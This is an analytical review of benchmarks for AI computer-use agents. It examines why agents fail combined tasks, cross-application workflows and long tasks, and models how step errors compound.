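The chance of failing each task separately explains almost none of this agent's lower success rate on pairs. Even if its true success rate on each easy task were only 97%, it should have completed 94% of the pairs.

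Furuta and colleagues calculated the same product for every combined task and found that it had a correlation of 0.69 with the average success of five agents. The product therefore accounts for about half of the variation in success between tasks, so it's a fair guide to which combinations are harder. But the correlation doesn't measure how far success falls, and for HTML-T5++ it fell much further than the product predicts.

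Extra steps can't explain the gap either. Combined tasks take 7.2 steps on average and single tasks take 3.6, but an agent that makes almost no errors in four steps should make few in seven. The average instruction also grew from 8.5 tokens to 37.3, and each page held the elements of several tasks. Success was lower on tasks with longer instructions (a correlation of −0.58) and more deeply nested pages (−0.43). The agent may therefore have struggled with the long instruction or the crowded page rather than with the new combination itself.

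A further test with RCI helps to separate these explanations. On the same 20 pairs, Furuta and colleagues replaced the examples of the two parts with two worked examples of the combined task. The pages, instructions and number of steps stayed the same. Success rose from 71.5% to 82.9% on GPT-4 and from 46.9% to 56.8% on GPT-3.5. So about 10 points of the shortfall seem to come from the novelty of the combination, though a worked example also shows details such as how to refer to a particular button. GPT-4 still failed on 17% of attempts, even though the prompt showed how to do the task.

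### The same task described in another order

The reversed instructions change even less, since only the wording differs and the page, the required actions and their order stay the same. One example is "select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". Fine-tuned agents lost 43% of their successes and prompted agents lost 28%. The demonstrations and examples had nearly always described actions in the order of execution, and the fine-tuned models, which were small, had less general knowledge of English to fall back on. Even with worked examples of the combined tasks, RCI on GPT-4 fell from 82.9% to 71.8%.

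HTML-T5++ lost half of its successes on pairs of easy tasks but only about 4 points on tasks spread over several pages. Perhaps this is because the second page appears only after the agent finishes the first, which forces the right order. However, it also lost little on combinations of an easy and a harder task, where nothing forced an order. There were only five multi-page tasks, so the difference may also be due to chance in which tasks were chosen.

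All of these models are from 2023, so the scores are of historical interest. Just replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 roughly doubled RCI's success on combined tasks. A current model would probably have little trouble with the word "after" in a sentence this short. The design is still more useful than the scores, because few of the later benchmarks below report success on the separate parts of their tasks.

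### OSExpert: combined functions in office software

OSWorld's tasks mostly use one function of a program at a time. In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept OSWorld's LibreOffice and GIMP but wrote tasks that chain several functions. These are the "long" tasks in their benchmark, OSExpert-Eval, although they are long only by OSWorld's standards. An expert needs at most 14 steps, and agents had a limit of 30.

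The best existing agent in the comparison was Agent-S3 running on GPT-5. It completed 8% of the 24 LibreOffice tasks and 6% of the six GIMP tasks, which amounts to two LibreOffice tasks, plus one GIMP task in one of its three runs.

Liu and colleagues say the benchmark raises only "compositionality and complexity", but it raises both together and doesn't test the component functions separately. OSWorld scores are a rough substitute for such tests. Qwen-3-VL-8B, a small open model, solved between 30% and 45% of OSWorld's tasks in the three LibreOffice programs. If a long task is like three of those in a row, multiplying the success rates suggests the model should succeed 3% to 9% of the time, or on one or two tasks out of 24. It solved none, which is close to that estimate.

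Agent-S3 scored 62.6% on OSWorld as a whole. At that rate, it would complete three tasks in a row about 25% of the time, or in about six of 24 attempts. It succeeded only twice, which suggests an additional problem, but the sample is small, and nobody has established that three is the right number of tasks to assume.

The rest of the paper is about a remedy. Before it receives any tasks, the agent explores the application on its own, in a procedure that Liu and colleagues call GUI-DFS (depth-first search):

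1. The agent lists the menus and buttons it can see and puts them on a stack of things to try.
2. It takes the most recent item, restarts the application, repeats the actions that lead there, and tries the next action.
3. A feedback module judges the result. If the action opened something further, such as a submenu, the new options go on the stack. If it completed a function, the agent saves the plan and the actions as a procedure. If it failed, the agent retries up to four times and then records the function as one it can't do.
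4. When the search ends, the agent proposes tasks that combine several of the saved functions, and stores procedures for those too.

Given a real task, a small language model trained on the saved procedures writes the whole plan at once. If the plan fails, the agent goes back to planning step by step, with the relevant procedures in its prompt. If the task depends on a function that the agent never managed to use during exploration, the agent stops early and reports why.

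With this preparation, an agent based on Qwen-3-VL-8B improved from 0% to 33% on the long GIMP tasks and from 0% to about 30% (roughly nine of the 30 tasks) on the long LibreOffice ones. On ordinary OSWorld tasks in the same programs, it improved by at most 4.3 points. Exploration therefore helped much more with combined functions than with single ones. Removing the procedures for fine-grained actions didn't change the scores on the long tasks in either program, so precise mouse work wasn't the obstacle there.

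I would be wrong to call this compositional generalisation without qualification.

During exploration, the agent practised its own combinations of skills, some of which may have resembled the test tasks. If so, the method works by making new combinations familiar. To save money, Liu and colleagues also limited exploration in GIMP and LibreOffice to the parts most relevant to the test tasks. Even so, the agent visited 721 states in GIMP, and exploring one application with GPT-5 cost $20 to $50. The written plan may also account for part of the gain by improving the agent's planning.

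### UI-CUBE: single controls and whole workflows

Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025), in *UI-CUBE*, report one of the steepest falls in success rate between simple and complex tasks. They work for UiPath, which sells automation software, and they tested the company's own agent alongside others. The 136 simple tasks each involve an interface element such as a date picker or a searchable list. The 90 complex ones include copying data between documents and filling in records in imitations of business programs such as SAP and Salesforce. The agents used screen control only. Averaged over three screen resolutions, they completed 67% to 85% of the simple tasks and 9% to 19% of the complex ones.

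Cristescu and colleagues call this a capability cliff and attribute it to basic limitations in memory, planning and coordination. People completed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones. Agents reached 68% to 87% of human performance on the simple tasks but 15% to 32% on the complex ones. The researchers argue that this proportion would have stayed the same if the gap were only a matter of scale.

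But the proportion should shrink even if the agents' only weakness is a higher error rate per step, because that disadvantage compounds. People took 5.6 steps on the average simple task and 41.4 on the average complex one, 7.4 times as many. Raising each simple-task score to the power of 7.4 gives the success rate to expect if errors stay equally frequent. The table does this for the middle resolution, 1080p:

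| | Simple tasks | Expected on complex tasks | Observed on complex tasks | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 73.5% | 10% | 11.9% | 1.16 |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 84.6% | 29% | 16.4% | 0.56 |
| UiPath's agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 24% | 13.4% | 0.56 |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 mini | 89.0% | 42% | 26.9% | 0.64 |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 91.2% | 51% | 28.4% | 0.56 |
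| People (resolution not given) | 97.9% | 85% | 61.2% | 0.72 |

Most of the sharp drop in performance disappears. Four of the five agents did worse than expected, but so did people, by a somewhat smaller margin. Cristescu and colleagues give reasons for the human errors that have little to do with combining skills, such as unfamiliar software and having to type out data in a strict format.

This baseline is crude, and it depends on the resolution. On the smallest screen, UiPath's agent with GPT-5 was expected to complete 64% of the complex tasks but completed 17.9%. On the largest, it did better than expected. A small screen probably adds more scrolling to long tasks than to short ones.

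The step limit may account for some of what remains. UiPath's page about the benchmark lists a limit of 50 steps, but people averaged 73 steps on the copy-and-paste tasks and 75 on the business-process tasks. Together, these make up 50 of the 90 complex tasks. An agent may need fewer steps than a person if typing a whole sentence counts as one step, but many runs must have been close to the limit.

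Cristescu and colleagues cite two older results in support, but these are also close to what you would get by multiplying the success rates on simpler tasks. In OfficeBench, agents' success rate fell from 64.5% on tasks in one application to 21.4% on tasks in three, and 0.645 cubed is 27%. In WorkArena++, GPT-4o's fell from 42.7% on single tasks to 3% on combined tasks with step-by-step instructions, which is about the rate expected for completing four single tasks in a row. CompWoB is stronger evidence than any of these results because its best fine-tuned agent had near-perfect skills to begin with.

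### Giving the agent the same work whole or in pieces

Another approach is to keep the task the same and change only how the agent receives it. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (Guo, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces UI-NEXUS, a set of 100 task templates in 50 phone apps. The tasks take about 14 steps when done efficiently. On a subset of them, agents did much better when they received the instruction split by hand into self-contained subtasks than when they received it whole, so they had many of the necessary skills but failed to use them in the full task.

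But splitting a task removes several obstacles at once. Each run is shorter, the person who splits the task has in effect written the plan, and the agent no longer has to remember which parts are left. The comparison therefore shows that the whole task is harder than its parts, but not which of these obstacles makes it harder. None of the experiments described here changes only the combination of skills. CompWoB's worked examples and reversed instructions, from 2023, come closest.

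Guo and colleagues also sort tasks by how their parts depend on each other. In a simple concatenation, the parts are independent, as in setting an alarm and then sending a message. In a context transition, one part needs the result of another, as in sending a message that contains an address from an email. A "deep dive" also requires reasoning between the parts, as in adding up a month's expenses before reporting them. These categories help with diagnosis because an agent that fails at simple concatenation can't be failing because it lost a result between one part and the next.

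The scheduler AGENT-NEXUS automates the splitting of tasks into subtasks. It hands an existing phone agent one subtask at a time and stores the results that later subtasks need. It improved success rates by 24% to 40%, though some of this gain may come from the general language model it adds for reading and reasoning.

### Why a combination fails

At least four mechanisms can make a skill fail in company when it works alone. Each suggests a different repair, and trying the repair is a way to test the diagnosis:

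| Mechanism | Example in the travel expense claim | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions interfere | The agent should round the daily allowance and rounds the receipt total as well | Give one instruction at a time |
| A precondition isn't met | A "file saved" message is still open, and the agent types the account code into it | Put the program in the state that the next skill needs |
| A side effect | The agent sorts the list of charges by date, then copies an amount from the row number it noted earlier | Undo the earlier skill's other changes |
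| A skill is tied to its setting | The agent can fill in a date on a simple form but not on one with three date fields | Practise the skill on the full form |

CompWoB's failures include clear cases of interference. When told to select the option "yE" and then enter "Juan" in a text field, Synapse on GPT-3.5 typed "yE" into the text field, applying the action from one half of the instruction to the object from the other. In UI-NEXUS, agents sometimes carried out the requirements for one app while in another. Agents in both benchmarks also left out parts of the instruction. With GPT-4, such errors became rarer in CompWoB, and small slips, such as writing "Submit" for "submit", made up more of the failures.

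A missing precondition can be information as well as a state of the screen. Guo and colleagues describe agents that didn't pass on a result from one subtask and invented content to replace it in the next. The final message or form then looks complete, and a reader who sees only this output might conclude that the agent made the content up for no reason.

Side effects are harder to spot because the skill that caused the damage worked as intended. In CompWoB, for example, an attempt ends when the agent reaches a final state, such as by pressing the login button. Pressing it is the right way to finish a single-task page, but in a combined task it can end the attempt before the agent has done the rest. To measure such effects, an evaluator would have to check after every skill what else had changed.

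Synapse's hand-tuned prompts are the clearest case of skills tied to their setting. They worked almost perfectly on the pages they were written for but poorly when another task shared the page. OSExpert works within this limitation by storing each procedure for one particular application, so a different program, or a redesigned version of the same one, may require a new round of exploration.

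## Carrying work across applications and platforms

Much office work consists of moving a record from one program to another, and each move adds chances to fail that work inside a single program doesn't have. Suppose a supplier emails a confirmation of order 00417, dated 03/04/2026 (3 April), for €1,284.50. The agent has to enter the order in a purchasing spreadsheet and then request payment through a web form. It may be good at reading email, editing spreadsheets and filling in forms, and still make any of these errors:

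| What the agent has to do | Where it goes wrong | Can this happen without a screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a value exactly | Email to spreadsheet: it reads 00417 in a screenshot and types 00471 | Rarely, because code can pass the value on in a variable |
| Convert a format | In the spreadsheet: American date settings turn 03/04/2026 into 4 March | Yes |
| Match identifiers | Spreadsheet to form: it takes the supplier number from the row of a company with a similar name | Yes |
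| Keep track of windows | In the spreadsheet: last year's workbook is also open, and it enters the order there | Less often, though code can still open the wrong file |
| Avoid repeating an action | In the form: no confirmation appears, so it goes back to check the spreadsheet, returns and submits again | Yes |

An early error can carry over into later applications. If the spreadsheet has the wrong date, the agent can copy that date accurately into the form, and only a comparison with the original email would reveal the mistake.

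Benchmarks contain similar tasks. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to find a restaurant order in a delivery app, the matching charge in a banking app and the receipt in an email, and to write down any difference in price. File conversion also causes trouble. *OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that had to edit a PDF by converting it to a Word document, changing it and converting it back, but instead tried to edit the PDF directly, which none of the available operations could do.

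### One, two and three applications in 2024

In 2024, no agent completed more than 7.6% of the 101 tasks in the original OSWorld that span several applications, while people completed 73%. The gap in agents' success rates between these tasks and single-application tasks depended on the model and the type of screen input it received. The single-application figures below are calculated from the published totals.

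| Agent and input | One application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accessibility tree | 15.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4V, screenshot with numbered elements | 13.7% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4V, screenshot only | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, screenshot only | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| People | 72.0% | 73.3% |

When given only screenshots, GPT-4V and GPT-4o did no worse on tasks involving several applications than on tasks involving one, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from about 6.1% to 3.6%. All three models failed nearly every task, probably because of misclicks, so their success rates had little room to fall when a task involved more applications.

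Xie and colleagues took many single-application tasks from forums, tutorials and help sites, but they found few examples online that combined programs, so they devised many of the multi-application tasks themselves. The models' training data may therefore have included solutions to the single-application tasks but not to the multi-application ones.

These results are out of date. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on the repaired benchmark, failing about 50 tasks. Even if all of them involved several applications, the model would still have completed at least 45% of the multi-application tasks.

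OfficeBench varied the number of applications more deliberately, with 93 tasks in one application, 95 in two and 112 in three. It has no screen. The agent calls text operations such as `read_excel_file` and `send_email`, and it can use only the current application's operations until it calls `switch_app`. These scores are from 2024 as well:

| | One application | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 60.0% | 21.4% |
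| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 50.6% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.9% | 32.6% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.8% | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| People | 96% | 96% | 88% |

Adding a second application lowered the agents' success rates only slightly, but adding a third eliminated most of their successes. If every application carried the same risk of failure, GPT-4o's score with three applications would be roughly what was observed, but its score with two would have been lower than observed, at about 42%.

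One possible explanation is that the three-application tasks are also longer, because Wang and colleagues made them by extending two-application tasks. In one two-application task, for example, the agent reads a list of participants from a spreadsheet and creates a calendar event for each. In the extended version, it must also email every participant.

They also tested the effect of switching between applications by giving the agent every application's operations at once. On tasks with two or three applications, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 39.1% to 35.7% and Llama 3's rose from 21.7% to 24.2%, so having to call `switch_app` was evidently not what limited these agents.

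### Familiar and unfamiliar applications

AppWorld also removes the screen, and gives agents more freedom than OfficeBench does. It simulates nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment app Venmo, with data for about 100 fictitious users. The agent writes Python code that calls the applications' 457 API functions. *Position* (2026) reports that tasks use an average of 1.8 applications and 9.5 API functions, and that the output of some calls is the input to later ones.

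An agent in AppWorld can't misclick or lose a window, and it can carry an order total between applications without retyping it. If success still falls when a task involves more applications, the cause has to be something else, such as matching the wrong records or not knowing what a function does.

AppWorld also varies how familiar the applications are to the agent. *ProST* (2025) lists 105 training tasks, 60 validation tasks, 168 ordinary test tasks and 417 "challenge" tasks that involve applications the agent meets only in the test. If an agent trained on the first set does well on the ordinary tasks and badly on the challenge tasks, it may have learned habits that work only in the applications it practised on. However, the two test sets contain different tasks, so the challenge tasks may just be harder. The split means less for a general model that has not practised on any of AppWorld's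 simulated applications.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the app. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, has 100 tasks on Android phones, such as setting an alarm for 6:00 PM, and 52 apps in ten categories. Eleven of the apps come from AndroidWorld, an older benchmark, and the rest are new. Each attempt stays within one category of app, so the number of applications does not affect the comparison.

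Eleven agents averaged 38.7% on the original apps and 27.3% on the new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, fell from 81.1% to 52.1% on tasks taken from AndroidWorld. A person had to be able to finish every task in every app, but some of the drop may still be because the new apps are harder, not because they are unfamiliar.

Results for one small model, UI Voyager-4B, are clearer evidence of familiarity. On AndroidWorld's own tasks, it scored 53.9% in the original apps and 28.6% in the new ones, a loss of nearly half. On new tasks that Tran and colleagues wrote, it scored 23.2% and 19.1%, a loss of less than a fifth. If the new apps were merely harder, the two losses should be similar, so the model seems to have learned particular tasks in particular apps. Averaged over all 13 systems in the study, though, the drop was about 13 percentage points for both kinds of task.

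Giving agents a list of subgoals did not make up for their unfamiliarity with an app. A subgoal such as "save the contact" is of limited use to an agent that can't find the save button. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of subgoals from each instruction, without seeing any app, and five agents received the list with the task. Their success rate rose by 3.2 points in five categories, including maps and contacts, and fell by 3.5 points in the other five, including calendars and notes. In the first five categories, the lists seemed to help more in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3), though both estimates are uncertain.

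### OS-Omni: the same agents on six platforms

Switching operating systems changes even more than switching apps. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks in November 2026. Each of six platforms has 48 tasks, and the other 12 tasks cross between a desktop computer and a phone. The web tasks run in a browser on Linux. People averaged about 68 steps per task, and agents were allowed at least 300. Agents saw only screenshots and their three most recent steps. A program inspected the saved files and records afterwards.

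| | Linux | Web | Android | Windows | macOS | iOS | Across devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 76.9% | 72.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 70.8% | 81.3% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 87.5% | 77.1% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 81.3% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 22.9% | 41.7% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 33.3% |

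Averaged over the seven columns, Opus 5.5 scored 68.5%, and people with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks before scored 77.3%. All three frontier models beat these people on Linux, but the best model scores on iOS and macOS were 33.5 and 25.6 points below the human scores. With 48 tasks per platform, Opus 5.5's 41.7% on iOS has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 56%, so chance can't explain the iOS gap.

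Unfamiliar applications don't seem to explain the differences between platforms. Shen and colleagues built 18 applications of their own, such as the online bank OpenBank, so that they could control the data. Only two of the Linux tasks use these applications, compared with 27 on macOS and 27 on iOS. However, 43 of the Android tasks and all 48 web tasks also use them, and the frontier models did well there.

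Task length doesn't generally explain the differences either. People took the most steps on macOS (89 on average), but agents did worst on iOS, where people took fewer. Action format may matter on iOS, where the prompt allowed one structured action at a time, while desktop agents could write several lines of mouse and keyboard code. But it can't explain the macOS results, because agents there used the same kind of code as on Linux.

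The remaining explanations are experience with the platform itself or differences between the tasks. OSWorld runs on Linux and AndroidWorld on Android, so developers have had years to practise on both. Apple's systems require Apple hardware, which makes practice runs harder to produce in bulk. Unequal experience could plausibly explain the pattern, but OS-Omni doesn't test this, since its tasks also differ between platforms.

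In the 12 cross-device tasks, an Android phone appears in a window on a Linux or Windows desktop. The agent edits or creates a file on the phone, moves it to the desktop, uses it to build a document in LibreOffice and sends results back to the phone. Opus 5.5 completed 10 of the 12, the same share as people. Its average success rate on the three platforms involved was 76%, equivalent to about nine of the 12 tasks, so there is no sign that crossing between devices lowered its success. GPT-6 Astra averaged 78% on those platforms but completed seven of the 12 tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon averaged 74% but completed six. With so few tasks, these shortfalls could be due to chance.

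Some failures in OS-Omni would do real damage. In OpenBank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In the travel application OpenTrip, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required one was missing. Counting the bookings would not have revealed either error. The applications keep a lasting record of events such as transfers, so the checking program can catch duplicates that the final screen may not show.

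Both duplicates happened inside one application, so this kind of error can happen without switching applications, but switching makes it easier to make. After three steps in the spreadsheet, an agent with OS-Omni's short history no longer has the screenshot in which it pressed "Submit". Unless it wrote down that it had paid, it has to check the payment application for proof before trying again.

Shen and colleagues also found that agents lost copied information between applications, forgot to produce required files, or made a visible change without saving it. In tasks that spanned several applications, agents typically completed a plausible intermediate step but left out a calendar event or a follow-up message.

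### Is the number of applications itself a cause?

Shen and colleagues conclude that tasks across applications are harder than tasks within one. Their benchmark has 53 cross-application tasks, but they published success rates by platform, so the size of the difference is unknown. iOSWorld, which simulates an iPhone with 26 apps that share one fictional owner's data, reports separate rates for single-app and multi-app tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 81.5% of the tasks in one app and 36.7% of those spanning two to eight apps.

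Length accounts for some of that difference. Opus 4.6 took an average of 16.4 steps on single-app tasks and 38.2 on multi-app tasks, with a limit of 50. Across five models, 55% of failed attempts at multi-app tasks used all 50 steps. The success rate levelled off by step 20 on single-app tasks but was still rising around step 40 on multi-app tasks, so a higher limit would probably have narrowed the gap.

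Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 92.6% of single-app tasks and 35.0% of those with several apps, a gap that accumulated risk alone may explain. If each app added the same independent risk, a single-app rate of 92.6% would fall to 35% only with about 14 apps, and no task in this group uses more than eight. But the single-app rate is based on only 27 tasks, and the true rate could be as low as 77%, in which case four apps would be enough.

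The figures for Opus 4.6 come from runs in which it received a list of the elements on the screen and could open an app with a single command. From screenshots alone, it passed only 20.0% of the tasks with several apps. Jang and colleagues examined the 26 tasks of all kinds that it failed from screenshots but passed with the extra help. About 70% of the failed runs included trouble on the home screen or in switching apps. Switching was easy in OfficeBench, where it took one text command, but it was an obstacle on a phone screen. Some of the apparent difficulty in coordinating applications is therefore difficulty in operating the screen.

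A third group of iOSWorld tasks shows that the number of apps alone doesn't determine difficulty. These tasks require the agent to find patterns in the owner's data, such as the most common commute, and involve 4.4 apps on average. With the extra help, Opus 4.6 passed 54.3% of them and 36.7% of the ordinary multi-app tasks, although both took it just under 40 steps. With screenshots alone, it did worse on the pattern tasks, passing 8.7% of them and 20.0% of the others. Scattered information seems to hurt most when the agent also has trouble reaching and reading it.

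*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to separate the effect of the number of applications from that of task length. Its benchmark has 181 office tasks on Windows, most of them involving two or more applications. Tasks in a single application need at least 9.7 actions on average, and simple sequences across applications need at least 18.1, so the paper compares selected tasks of each kind with similar minimum lengths, 10.9 and 11.3 actions. Success fell from 46.2% with one application to 14.3% with several, and the average share of intermediate checks passed fell from 65.7% to 35.1%. The step limit can't explain these drops, because agents had 15 steps for single-application tasks and 25 for those with several applications.

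They take this as a sign that switching context and keeping track of information across applications are the main obstacles, but the evidence is weaker than that. The two success rates match 6 of 13 tasks and 1 of 7, or multiples of these. With groups that small, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

The matched tasks also weren't equally hard in other respects. No model in the main results completed more than 42% of all the single-application tasks. So if the 46.2% comes from one of those models, the matched single-application tasks were easier than average, despite being slightly longer.

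Some failures may also not have come from carrying work across applications, because they happened too early. On feasible tasks with several applications, 39% of Gemini 3 Pro's runs and 23% of Gemini 3 Flash's had failed by the first checkpoint, when there is usually little to carry over. Opening files with Chinese names was one source of trouble. The harness may also have contributed, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the tasks when working from screenshots but scored 62.9% on OSWorld with 100 steps.

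A cleaner test would keep the facts, operations and number of steps the same and change only whether the work takes place in one program or several. The supplier's message, the order table and the payment form could be three pages of one business program in the first version and three separate programs in the second. If agents succeeded less often in the second version, the boundary between programs would itself be a cause of failure. A third version could measure the effect of scattered information by putting every necessary fact in the supplier's message, so that the agent still visits three programs but has nothing to look up in the other two.

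AppWorld's approach would allow the same experiment without a screen, by grouping identical functions under one application or under three. Misclicks and hidden windows couldn't cause a drop in performance there. If performance dropped only in the on-screen version, the first fix to try would be better tools for opening applications and moving data between them.

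## Planning a long task and executing it without error

Tasks that span several applications tend to be long, and agents fail long tasks more often than short ones, even when every part is familiar. An agent can make a bad plan, for example by submitting a travel expense claim before collecting the receipts. It can also make a good plan but make a mistake carrying it out, for example by typing 421.50 instead of 412.50 at step 190. People call both "long-horizon failure", but fixing one wouldn't fix the other.

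### How small slips add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing two steps is *p* × *p*, and its chance of completing *n* steps is

P(success) = *p<sup>n</sup>*

If the expense claim takes 318 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes it about 4% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it about 73% of the time. On a ten-step task, the same agents would succeed about 90% and 99% of the time, so a short test would hide most of the difference.

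The half-life is the number of steps at which success falls to 50%. Setting *p<sup>h</sup>* = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

*h* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, its chance of having made no errors falls to about half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, this half-life is 693 steps. When errors are rare, the half-life is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

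Agents can also notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, only the rest do harm, and its effective success rate per step becomes

*p′* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

| Steps right first time | Errors repaired | Effective rate per step | Half-life | Success on 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 99% | 69 steps | 4% |
| 99% | 50% | 99.5% | 138 steps | 20% |
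| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | 693 steps | 73% |
| 99.9% | None | 99.9% | 693 steps | 73% |

Repairing 90% of errors therefore raises the success rate as much as making 90% fewer errors. Repairs take extra steps, but the 99% agent makes about three errors in 318 steps. If each repair takes ten steps, its success rate falls only from 73% to about 71%.

Repairing 90% of errors is demanding, though, because the agent has to notice each error and then fix it. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it repairs just over 90%. Agents are known to be weak at noticing errors, as Yin and colleagues found with websites that displayed "Saved" without saving. Some errors, such as a duplicate bank transfer, may be impossible to undo.

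The agent can also fail at planning. If it makes a workable plan with probability *q*, its success rate is *q* × *p<sup>n</sup>*. With *q* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.999, it completes the 318-step claim 51% of the time. Giving it a correct plan would raise this to 73%, while perfect execution of its own plans would raise it to 70%. In practice, *q* probably also falls with length, because longer tasks require more planning.

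### Unequal steps and clustered errors

Real steps aren't equally hard. If 308 of the 318 steps are routine and succeed 99.99% of the time, while ten are difficult and succeed 90% of the time, the agent completes the task 34% of the time. Adding another 318 routine steps would lower this only to 33%, but someone who assumed all steps were equally hard would predict 11%. An agent's success may therefore depend much more on the number of difficult steps than on the total.

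Errors also cluster in particular runs. For example, an agent that made no errors in half of its runs and got 2% of steps wrong in the other half would have an average step accuracy of 99%. It would complete 318 steps without error about 50% of the time, rather than the 4% expected if every run had the same 1% error rate. GPT-5.6-Sol's results on OSWorld-Pro show a milder version of this pattern.

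The formula *p<sup>n</sup>* is still a useful baseline, but to apply it, an evaluator needs to know which steps fail and whether the failures occur in the same runs, as well as the average error rate.

### Tests that score only the plan

PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model writes the full sequence of moves, and a program checks whether it would work. GPT-4 solved about a third of the standard puzzles. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved about 98%, but only about 53% when the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words. The renamed puzzles have the same solutions, so part of the model's success depended on familiar wording.

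TravelPlanner (2024) tests whether a model can plan a trip of several days that fits a budget and other constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time when it had to gather the information itself. Gathering information wasn't the only obstacle, because the best model succeeded only 4.4% of the time even with all the information provided.

Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, and neither closely resembles computer use. An agent filing an expense claim can't write its whole plan at the start, because it learns the rules and amounts as it works and a new email may change them.

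Another test of planning is how much a supplied plan helps. Self-written plans produced small gains in *DCAS*, and giving phone agents lists of subgoals had mixed results, which suggests that a rough outline adds little for models that can already work one out.

Current models still have trouble deciding what to do when answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, judged none of the designs useful. The test measures research judgment as much as planning, but it includes choosing a worthwhile goal, a part of planning that block puzzles leave out.

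### Execution with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models execute a task when they don't have to plan it. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their values and add them to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), it only had to carry out the instructions.

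Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their totals soon went wrong. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in the main test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its success rate per turn must therefore have averaged no more than about 95.5%. In this test the models answered without first reasoning in writing. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn.

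Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it was lower still when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty was keeping the total correct while doing something else, so the failure is partly one of combining skills as well as one of execution.

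**Models also made more errors after seeing their own errors.** Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, but they did worse as the number of wrong answers in it increased. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake.

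Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake, because until then the history is correct. The fall to 50% within 15 turns must therefore have another cause. Once an agent has made an error, self-conditioning makes it harder to recover, which lowers *r*, the share of errors repaired, in the formula.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their earlier reasoning was deleted between turns, and they didn't refer back to their old answers, so either the training or the deletion could explain this. Telling models to recheck their work gave mixed results, partly because they made new errors while checking.

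Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns did help, but doing this is risky for computer use. A running total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, whereas an agent that can no longer see its early steps may lose track of the requirement that each hotel night have its own receipt.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

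| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in about 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in about 540 |

Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

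These numbers don't carry over to steps on a screen. Looking up a word is much simpler than finding a charge on a bank's website, and the experiment's environment never changes. The experiment also delivers the plan one piece at a time, so the model can't lose its place, and it counts any mistake as failure, so it doesn't account for agents that recover from their mistakes. It does show that a model can fail a long task even when given a perfect plan.

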